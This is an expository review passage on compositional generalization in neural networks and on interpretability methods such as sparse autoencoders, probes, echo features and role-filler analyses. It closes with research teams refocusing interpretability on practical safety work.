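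The theorem is compatible with the findings of Chaabouni and colleagues, whose networks communicated almost perfectly about new objects using codes that scored low on compositionality. Their receivers had several layers and could disentangle a message before it reached the last one, so the theorem, if it applied at all, would apply to the last layer's input vectors and not to the messages. Chaabouni and colleagues also tested each pair of networks after training on one large random set, whereas the theorem requires success with every permitted training set.

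Stability is the most demanding assumption. Without it, an encoder could shift each object's vector within the correct region without causing any readout errors. Uselis and colleagues give examples of representations that allow perfect linear classification but are far from additive. They describe exact stability as an idealization and expect real networks to satisfy it only approximately. They also assume a fixed encoder and a readout that researchers retrain many times, although in practice the encoder usually learns from one data set.

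### Measurements on trained networks

Uselis and colleagues then measured how closely existing encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families fit the theorem. SigLIP, like CLIP, learns from captioned images. The test images came from three collections, each varying in four to seven attributes, such as the animal shown, its size, its texture and the background.

They estimated the vector for each attribute value, such as "red", by averaging the representations of all images with that value. Their linear factorization score, R², is the share of the variation in the representations that sums of these vectors explain. They calculated it using only the directions that trained linear readouts rely on, and first rescaled the representations so that no direction dominated. An artificial representation that encoded only one of two attributes, plus some noise, scored 0.991 without rescaling and 0.564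 with it.

The trained networks scored 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The ranges overlap because they combine different collections, but every network beat the baseline on each collection. The sums still left roughly half of the variation unexplained, so the networks are only partly additive.

They came closer to meeting the perpendicularity condition. The average cosine similarity between directions for different attributes was 0.09 to 0.12, where 0 means perpendicular. In an untrained network it was 0.32, so training seems to have made the directions closer to perpendicular.

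Uselis and colleagues tested whether this structure goes with better generalization by training linear readouts on a tenth of the combinations and measuring their accuracy on unseen ones. On all three collections, networks with higher factorization scores were more accurate, and an untrained network was near the bottom on both measures. The DINO networks fitted the same pattern as those trained with captions, so the relationship does not depend on language.

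The correlation does not show that additive structure causes generalization, because a better-trained network might do better on both measures for other reasons. Bad readouts could also lower both the factorization score and the accuracy, because the score uses the readouts' own directions. A stronger test would be to change how additive one network's representations are without changing the information in them.

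### More data or more combinations?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, had already studied when additive structure develops. They trained a standard vision network to name two attributes of an image, such as a digit and its colour, and varied how many of the possible pairs appeared in training:

| Pairs included in training | Accuracy on new pairs | Structure of the representations |
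|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | About chance | Attributes hard to decode |
| 25–75% | 60–80% | Attributes decodable, additive structure starting to develop |
| Over 75% | Above 90% on most image collections | Strongly additive (R² above 0.8), with nearly perpendicular directions |

Adding more images of the same pairs helped very little. With four times as many images, accuracy on new pairs was still 60 to 80 percent lower than on familiar ones. However, each attribute in that test had three values, and each value appeared with only one partner. If every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, a network can name both attributes from the colour alone, and it will still be right on every additional image of a red 3. The result therefore applies to an extreme case, and it does not show how much additional images help when each value has several partners.

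Uselis and colleagues also proved that a network with exactly additive representations can generalize from very few combinations. If the vectors for the values are sufficiently independent, training linear readouts on two partners for each value is enough for them to classify every other pair correctly. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, 200 of the 10,000 pairs would be enough. But their own networks became strongly additive only after training on more than three quarters of all pairs, which left few new pairs to generalize to.

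Networks pretrained on large image collections can partly avoid this problem. With two partners for each value, the best of them identified at least one attribute in every dataset with over 90 percent accuracy. CLIP was best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes, but no network was perfect.

Redhardt and colleagues got more encouraging results with artificial tasks. Each task was a mathematical function that combined a few modules from a larger set. An ordinary network had to calculate the output from a description of the task and an input. The number of training tasks it needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks also did better on new tasks, even though they had more capacity to memorize. Redhardt and colleagues proved that the number of units needed to represent all the tasks grows only in proportion to the number of modules, while a network that memorized each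 task separately would need exponentially more.

The network generalized to new tasks even when it was given only examples of inputs and outputs, with no verbal description of the task or list of its modules. Across the six formats compared, R² on new tasks was between 0.95 and 1.00. A linear decoder could not recover the modules from the examples (R² = −0.23), but it could recover them from the network's third layer (R² = 0.90). The network had therefore extracted the modules from the examples and made them linearly decodable. Because the decoder was scored on new tasks, this is better evidence of reusable parts than decoding familiar tasks would be.

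Across networks of different sizes, success on new tasks was closely related to how well a linear decoder could recover the modules. Networks that failed had lost this information in their deeper layers, even when their input listed the modules explicitly. Liang and colleagues found a similar problem in the decoder that received perfectly separated coordinates but mixed them while generating the image.

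Good coverage of the tasks required every module to appear in training, and accuracy was lower when some modules were rare. The combinations also had to be connected, so that no group of modules appeared only with one another. Without that connection, the training combinations don't determine the additive code for some new combinations. Suppose red and blue appear only with circles and squares, while green and yellow appear only with triangles and stars. Adding a vector v to red and blue and subtracting it from circle and square leaves every training sum unchanged, but moves "red triangle" by v.

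### When structure is not enough

Designers can also build compositional structure into a network. In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) proved that such a network generalizes to new combinations under certain conditions. Their networks receive the properties of two small figures and draw both on one canvas, where one figure may partly hide the other. The main conditions are that the network draws each figure separately and combines the drawings by the same rule as the training images, and that training includes every possible version of each figure, with every part visible at some point. The network must also fit the training images perfectly.

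In Wiedemer and colleagues' main test, training images varied one figure at a time while the other stayed in a basic form. An ordinary network reached an R² of 0.948 on such images but −0.500 over all combinations, which is worse than drawing the average image every time. A network with the combining rule built in reached 0.957 and 0.951, respectively. The ordinary network could draw the images, since it reached 0.931 after training on random combinations. A network that broke one of Wiedemer and colleagues' conditions still reached 0.979 over all combinations, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

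Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, asked whether compositional representations are enough when nobody builds in a combining rule. They studied kernel models, in which training adjusts only a readout from a fixed representation. These models approximate very wide neural networks. In the representations they considered, the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts the inputs share. They proved that the output for a new pair of parts, a and b, always has the form

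f(a) + g(b).

Such a model cannot learn to recognize new pairs of items from the same group. If A and B belong to one group and D and E to another, the output should be high for the pairs AB and DE and low for AE and DB. But the outputs for AB and DE have the same sum as those for AE and DB, namely f(A) + g(B) + f(D) + g(E), so at least one of the four must be wrong, however well the model fits its training examples.

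Models can get new combinations wrong even when the task only requires addition. In one example, a model learns to add two numbers between −4 and 4 from pairs in which at least one number is 0. If a fifth of the representation encodes specific pairs instead of single numbers, the model's answers for new pairs are two thirds of the correct size, so 3 + 1 comes out as about 2.7. The readout assigns part of each training answer to the specific pair, and this part is missing when the pair is new. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. They found the same shrinkage in deep networks that learned to add values assigned to images.

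Another failure occurred when a context signal determined which of two features mattered. In the hardest version, the context alone predicted the correct answer for two thirds of the training examples, and kernel models got either all the new cases right or all of them wrong, depending on details such as depth. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest this sensitivity could explain why studies of disentanglement disagree so much.

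These failures are consistent with the converse of the 2026 theorem. That result applies to exactly additive representations, in which no part encodes specific pairs, and its readouts only identify the attributes. Additive structure can be enough to recognize familiar attributes in new combinations but not enough for every task that uses them.

### Binding, relations and negation

The theorem treats each image as a list of attributes. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that such a list does not capture how objects relate in space or which attributes belong to which object, known as binding. The theorem assigns one vector to each list, so a network could meet all three requirements and still lack binding.

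The same is true of relations. In the paper's opening example, a network that has seen many pictures of a cat on a person must recognize the person in a picture of a person on a cat. The readout only has to detect that a person is present, not who is on top.

Negation is also outside the theorem's scope. An operator for "not" acts on representations of conditions, and the theorem covers only representations of images.

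An additive code also limits which conditions a linear readout can detect. For the four coloured shapes, it can pick out 14 of the 16 sets of objects, including "red and circle" and "not a red circle". The two exceptions are the red circle with the blue square and the red square with the blue circle. Detecting either set requires comparing colour with shape, which a weighted sum cannot do, just as the kernel models could not compare groups. With three two-valued attributes, a linear readout can pick out 104 of the 256 sets, and with four, only 1,882 of 65,536. A network with an additive code would need further nonlinear layers to detect the rest, and the theorem does not require those layers to contain reusable logical operators.

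## What does this mean for taking a model's internals apart?

If a network stored colour and shape as separate vectors that add up, a researcher could understand every coloured shape by studying a few colours and a few shapes. Most attempts to reverse-engineer networks rely on an assumption of this kind, the linear representation hypothesis. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write it as

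x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ,

where x is the representation, each v is a vector of length 1 that stands for one feature, such as "red", and each a is the strength of that feature in the current input. The sum is sparse, which means that most of the strengths are zero for any one input.

This requires more than decodable features. The vector for "red" has to be the same for circles and squares, which is linear factorization again. The vectors also have to be nearly perpendicular, so that the dot product of x with a feature's vector gives roughly that feature's strength. In the vision networks that Uselis and colleagues measured, sums of attribute vectors explained only about half of the variation, so the hypothesis was at best partly true of those networks.

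A sparse autoencoder is designed to find the feature vectors without prior information about what they stand for. Training reduces the error in rebuilding representations from its dictionary of vectors, plus a penalty on the strengths assigned to those vectors. In the simplest version, this is an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the strengths. The vectors must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with very long vectors.

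### Composition and superposition

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes two reasons a network might spread information over many numbers. One is composition, in which inputs share parts, so "red" helps represent every red object. The other is superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than it has numbers.

The compositional code for the four coloured shapes represents four features with two numbers. Red is (1, 0), blue is (−1, 0), circle is (0, 1) and square is (0, −1). This works because no object is both red and blue, or both a circle and a square.

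Olah argues that the two strategies compete for space. Ten neurons that are each either on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. If features can occur in any combination, ten features need all 1,024 patterns. If only one feature ever occurs at a time, the same neurons can store 1,024 features, each with its own pattern. Real features fall between these extremes. Most are rare, so many combinations never occur, and a network can use the unused patterns for other features.

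Composition makes a network easier to understand, because the number of parts to study grows far more slowly than the number of things the network can represent. Superposition complicates this, because a single neuron takes part in several unrelated features. Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo the superposition and recover the parts, but their training does not always favour those parts.

### Why the tool prefers "red square"

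Suppose a network represents a red square as r + s, where r and s are perpendicular vectors of length 1 for "red" and "square". A sparse autoencoder can rebuild this vector perfectly in two ways:

| Dictionary entries | Strengths | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "Red" and "square" | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| A single "red square" vector, (r + s)/√2 | √2 | 1.41 |

The single vector has a lower penalty, so training favours it, although the network built the red square from two parts. The gap widens with more attributes. For an object with k attributes, the penalty is k when the tool uses parts and √k when it uses one composite. If the penalty is instead on the number of active features, the gap is even larger, at k versus 1.

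What limits this is the size of the dictionary. If each of k attributes has n possible values, a dictionary of parts needs nk entries and a dictionary of composites needs n to the power k:

| Attributes, with ten values each | Parts | Composites |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 100,000 |

No realistic dictionary can list every composite in a rich world, but listing even some of them can cause trouble. Once a dictionary contains all the parts, giving a spare entry to a common combination still lowers the penalty, so a larger dictionary can make the problem worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how features often keep fragmenting as dictionaries grow, with many new entries that are only narrower versions of old ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a related problem, feature absorption, in which a general feature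 fails to respond to some of the cases it should cover. For example, once "red square" has its own entry, the "red" feature may stop responding to red squares.

These errors can mislead researchers about whether a network is compositional. Someone who finds a "red square" feature might conclude that the network never separated colour from shape, when in fact the tool combined them.

### Toy networks with known features

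*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in practice, using data whose features were known. Each input had one of two "colours" and one of two "shapes", and all four combinations were equally common. A small network compressed each input into two numbers. It placed the two colours opposite each other and the two shapes opposite each other, just as in the compositional code. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on these pairs of numbers.

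The autoencoders mostly found the combinations. When colour and shape always had the same strength, only one of the five autoencoders shown in detail found even one original feature. When the two strengths varied independently, the autoencoders found the combinations even more cleanly. Penalising similar dictionary vectors did not help, because the four combinations are exactly as far apart as the four original features.

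Commenters on the study objected that the autoencoders had not really failed. When inputs always come in pairs, the data give no reason to prefer the researchers' basic features, "red" and "square", over "red square" and "red circle". Evan Anders largely accepted this for the data with equal strengths. This is a very small case of the ambiguity that Locatello and colleagues proved for disentanglement.

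The objection is weaker for another test, in which 75 percent of the inputs contained only a colour or only a shape. More of the autoencoders found the original features, but not reliably. The penalty cannot explain the remaining failures, because it should have favoured the parts. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the inputs are rebuilt perfectly, the penalty averages 0.63 for the parts and 0.77 for the combinations. One commenter had noticed that many of the autoencoders did not find the best solution even for their own training objective, perhaps because such tiny models easily get stuck.

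Two colours and two shapes are also an unusually favourable case for composites, because a dictionary of combinations needs four entries, the same number as a dictionary of separate colours and shapes. With ten of each, a given colour appears in a tenth of the inputs and a given combination in a hundredth. Anders and colleagues expected dictionaries to learn the parts rather than the combinations as the numbers grow, unless certain pairs nearly always occur together. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses a fairer toy world, with up to 100 features in 50 dimensions. Each feature is active 20 percent of the time, independently of the rest, so any given pair occurs together in only 4 percent of inputs.

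### Attempts at a remedy

Matryoshka sparse autoencoders train several nested dictionaries of features. The smallest must reconstruct the input without the others. With so few entries, "red" is more useful than "red square", so the smallest dictionary should learn the more general features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* builds on this design. *Tree SAE* instead arranges features in a hierarchy, from general to specific. This suits "animal" and "rabbit" better than colour and shape, because "red square" belongs under both "red" and "square", and a strict tree can place it under only one of them.

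Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, asked which part of a sparse autoencoder is at fault when it fails on new combinations of features. A sparse autoencoder calculates feature strengths in one pass through its encoder, while older sparse coding methods search for the best strengths for each input separately. The single pass did worse regardless of the amount of training data, the number of features or the sparsity. But Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who also tested two language models, conclude that the main difficulty is learning the right dictionary.

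The four coloured shapes show why a bad dictionary is so hard to make up for. Suppose "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" have perpendicular vectors, and the dictionary has learned composites for the three objects it has seen, which are the red circle, the red square and the blue circle. The only way to build a blue square from these is

blue circle + red square − red circle,

and a sparse autoencoder's strengths cannot be negative. The network may represent the new object perfectly well, but no choice of strengths lets the tool describe it.

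### What a list of features leaves out

Even a dictionary with exactly the right parts would leave out binding. In an example from Wattenberg and Viégas, the sum of a duck vector and a capybara vector is the same whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the capybara is perched on the duck.

A network could tell the two scenes apart by multiplying the vector for the object on top by a fixed matrix A before adding the vector for the object underneath. The scene is then Ax + y, where x is the vector for the top object and y is the vector for the bottom one. A sparse autoencoder would find two vectors for "duck", one for ducks on top and one for ducks underneath, and would list them as unrelated features. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. A thousand concepts would produce 2,000 features. If the network multiplied x and y together instead, as in the tensor product representation,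 there could be up to a million features, one for each ordered pair of concepts, and many would be too rare for the autoencoder to find.

They suggest looking for a single linear map that pairs up many apparently redundant features. Andreas and Klein similarly looked for one matrix that pairs each message with its negation. Finding such a map would shorten the list of features and reveal a rule the list had hidden.

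Echo features could also mislead people who try to change a network's behaviour. Suppose each word's representation contains a vector v if that word is toxic, and Av if the previous word was. A probe trained on the last word of each prompt might learn to detect Av and predict toxic replies quite accurately. But subtracting Av might have little effect on the replies if the network's next word depends mostly on v. Several studies have found that the best vector for predicting a behaviour differs from the best one for controlling it, but Wattenberg and Viégas present echo features only as a possible cause.

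Other forms of binding might not show up in a dictionary. A network could give two pieces of information the same arbitrary tag to mark that they belong together. Only the match between the tags would matter, so the tag itself would have no meaning for a dictionary entry to capture.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that role-filler structure can explain why several common tools work. They trained small recurrent networks that had never seen any text to copy or reverse lists of six numbers between 1 and 20, then fitted a tensor product formula to the encoder's vectors. When the original decoder received the formula's vectors instead, it gave the right output 99.97 percent of the time.

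A sparse autoencoder could describe the same networks with 120 features, one for each number in each position, such as "5 in second place". That description would be accurate but wouldn't show that "5 in second place" and "5 in third place" have anything in common. The formula needs only 26 vectors, 20 for the numbers and 6 for the positions. Zhang and McCoy used the formula to build versions of probes, sparse autoencoders and other tools that did about as well as the standard ones. A sparse autoencoder that works well is therefore weak evidence that a network stores a plain list, because it can work just as well on a network that binds fillers to roles.

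The formula fitted language models less closely. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", it explained more than 60 percent of the variation in large language models and more than 90 percent in models designed to represent whole sentences. Zhang and McCoy also chose the roles themselves and used sentences with a fixed structure, which makes the roles much easier to guess than in ordinary text or photographs.

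### Operators are not features

A list of features leaves out what the network does with them, as well as how it binds them together when storing them. An operator is a map from representations to representations, so it cannot be an entry in a dictionary of vectors. A sparse autoencoder trained on the messages of Andreas and Klein's network might list "red", "not red", "circle" and "not circle" as four features. Even if all four were correct, the list would not show that the same matrix turns "red" into "not red" and "circle" into "not circle". The list could support claim (a) and, with further tests, claim (b), but never claim (c).

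The same gap appears when researchers add up the effects of features. Suppose a later unit's activity is 1 when an object is both red and a circle, and 0 otherwise. Removing either feature lowers the activity by 1, so adding the two effects predicts a fall of 2 when both are removed, but the real fall is 1. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* measures such discrepancies by removing different subsets of features while keeping everything else in the representation fixed. The discrepancy makes it harder to explain behaviour feature by feature, but it is a useful clue for anyone looking for "and", since a network that only added its features could not produce it.

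Researchers can also supply logical operators from outside the model. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied Jaeger's conceptors, which have formulas for "and", "or" and "not", to three language models. They found that "and" is useful only when two concepts share directions. Sentiment and political leaning overlapped too little (about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1), but two related political topics, abortion and LGBTQ rights, overlapped enough (about 0.50).

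Such an "and" is a limited substitute for logical conjunction because it finds what two concepts share in the representation rather than the objects that satisfy both. In a well-disentangled network, colour and shape use perpendicular directions. If the conceptor for "red" covered only colour directions and the one for "circle" covered only shape directions, they would share no direction, and "red and circle" would come out empty, although red circles exist.

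### Regions instead of directions

Fel and colleagues question a more basic part of the linear representation hypothesis. After studying DINOv2, they proposed the Minkowski representation hypothesis, which replaces each group of feature directions with a set of typical examples, or archetypes, such as a rabbit among animals or brown among colours. Within a group, the network mixes the archetypes using weights that are never negative and add up to 1. A patch's representation is the sum of one mixture from each group.

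With three archetypes for colour, the possible mixtures fill a triangle with an archetype at each corner. Adding a shape mixture to a colour mixture shifts its point, and all the possible sums form a larger region called a Minkowski sum. Transformers could plausibly produce this structure because each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds up the outputs of all its heads.

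Under the linear hypothesis, moving a representation further along the "red" direction should keep making it redder. Under the Minkowski hypothesis, red is a corner of a region, and moving past that corner gives vectors that the network doesn't normally produce. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary would then only approximate the region.

The hypothesis also makes it harder to recover the parts. As in any additive code, adding a vector to every colour archetype and subtracting it from every shape archetype changes none of the sums. Researchers therefore cannot locate the archetypes from the final representations alone and would need other evidence, such as the outputs of individual heads. If the hypothesis is right, they would also need to re-examine the "Elsewhere" features and opposite pairs that Fel and colleagues found, because these all came from a tool built on the assumption that features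 are directions. For now, the hypothesis remains a proposal that fits some of the geometry of one network.

### Probes that find too much

Dictionaries can miss structure that a network has, and probes can find structure that the network does not use. In 2024, a debate began about "exclusive or", or XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) gave the language model LLaMA-2-13B statements about where cities are. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a statement met exactly one of two conditions, beginning with "Alice:" or containing "not".

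This was surprising because the model has no obvious use for that combination, and representing the two features separately does not automatically produce it. A linear readout cannot pick out sets of this kind, such as the red circle with the blue square, from an additive code. A probe that combined only the two separate features could do no better than "or", which is wrong when both are true and so scores 75 percent.

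If networks did this for all their features, taking them apart would be nearly impossible. Three features have seven combinations of this kind, counting the features themselves, and 20 have more than a million. Probes would also be less reliable. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for true statements using only statements without "not". In that data, "true" and "exactly one of true and negated" always have the same value, so the probe may learn a mixture of the two. They have opposite values in statements that contain "not".

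Later evidence suggests the effect is less general. One commenter tried a similar test on another model, and the probe never exceeded 75 percent on the combination, though it passed 90 percent on each separate feature. Another commenter found that a probe on the much smaller Pythia-70m exceeded 75 percent only in the last layer and at one stage of training. When Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, the probe no longer beat 75 percent, so the original result depends on training.

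Training could have this effect without teaching the model to compute XOR. One suggestion is interference, in which a network writes one feature slightly differently when another is present. Suppose two features a and b, each 0 or 1, produce the representation

(a, b, 0.1ab).

The third number is a small side effect, but a probe can use it to calculate XOR exactly. XOR equals a + b − 2ab, so the probe adds the first two numbers and subtracts 20 times the third. The probe will be nearly perfect as long as random variation in the third number stays well below 0.025, even if no later layer uses a signal that small.

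This particular combination might also be useful to a language model. Because "not" reverses whether a statement is true, a sentence is true if its basic claim is true or it contains "not", but not both. Another commenter suggested that a model might routinely combine other features with "not" in this way and use only some of the results. If so, the probe would have detected a by-product of something close to an operator, though its accuracy is the same under both explanations.

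A researcher can distinguish them with a causal test, changing the representation only along the direction the probe uses for XOR, leaving the two separate features as they were, and checking whether the model's output changes. In the representation with the small third number, setting that number to zero would destroy the probe's accuracy but might have no effect on the network. This is why Andreas and Klein's evidence for "not" is stronger than any probe result.

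Causal tests still need a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the usual statistical methods found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Meloux and colleagues recommend treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives.

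### Is a complete decomposition feasible?

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done much to develop sparse autoencoders, announced that it had shifted its focus away from explaining models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the earlier aim as decomposing models into interpretable components and working out how these interact to produce behaviour. The team now concentrates on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It made the change because a complete account had proved difficult and because the work had more urgent uses, such as investigating misbehaviour and monitoring models that increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning.

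Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve practical safety problems directly. The two teams' decisions don't prove that full decomposition is impossible, since they also reflect what the teams think is most useful now, but both teams have long experience of attempting it.

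Early evidence suggested that the dictionaries left out a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a single layer made a language model predict text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Explaining a whole network would require dictionaries at many layers, and the losses could accumulate. The estimate is old and relies on extrapolation, but it shows why a small reconstruction error can hide a large gap in an explanation.

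Some newer tools don't use a fixed dictionary. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent research, describes natural-language autoencoders, in which one model turns a representation into a written description and another rebuilds the representation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped trace unexpected replies in Russian to malformed training data.

A tool that describes a network's internals in text can express what a list of features cannot, such as "not red" or "a duck on top of a capybara". But the words "not" and "on top of" come from the model that writes the description. If such a tool described a network trained only on images as representing "not a rabbit", the description alone would not show whether the network represented negation or the phrase came only from the describing model. Text-based tools may therefore be excellent for monitoring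 but poorly suited to finding out whether logic arises without language.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, takes the opposite view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are its understandable parts. The best-known evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier with hardly any interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with an improved design but the same size and training data, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds, but these neurons did not mix unrelated things.

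Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neurons have one main job if you count their positive and negative activity separately, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. These figures depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on how broadly one defines a single job. Cammarata offers the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

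testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response from a pseudonymous writer, summarizes further evidence from Goodfire. In one kind of model, removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations increased the prediction error by only 2.9 percent. The response questions what such results establish, because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. An explanation of a neuron depends on the inputs used to find it, just as only a red triangle could distinguish "red and not square" from "red circle".

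If Cammarata is right, researchers could skip the dictionaries and so avoid their bias toward combined features such as "red square". That would make it much easier to establish what individual units respond to, but it would not by itself show how the units work together. Even if every neuron were perfectly interpretable, a network could still have a separate neuron for every negated condition, as seems to be the case with the rule neurons in Othello-GPT.

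Othello-GPT is a good test of both positions because it is small, it learned without words, and the rules of Othello are fully known. A complete explanation of the network would have to predict its moves on boards the researchers had not used to develop the explanation, and show where the network reuses a rule and where it stores a separate copy for each square.
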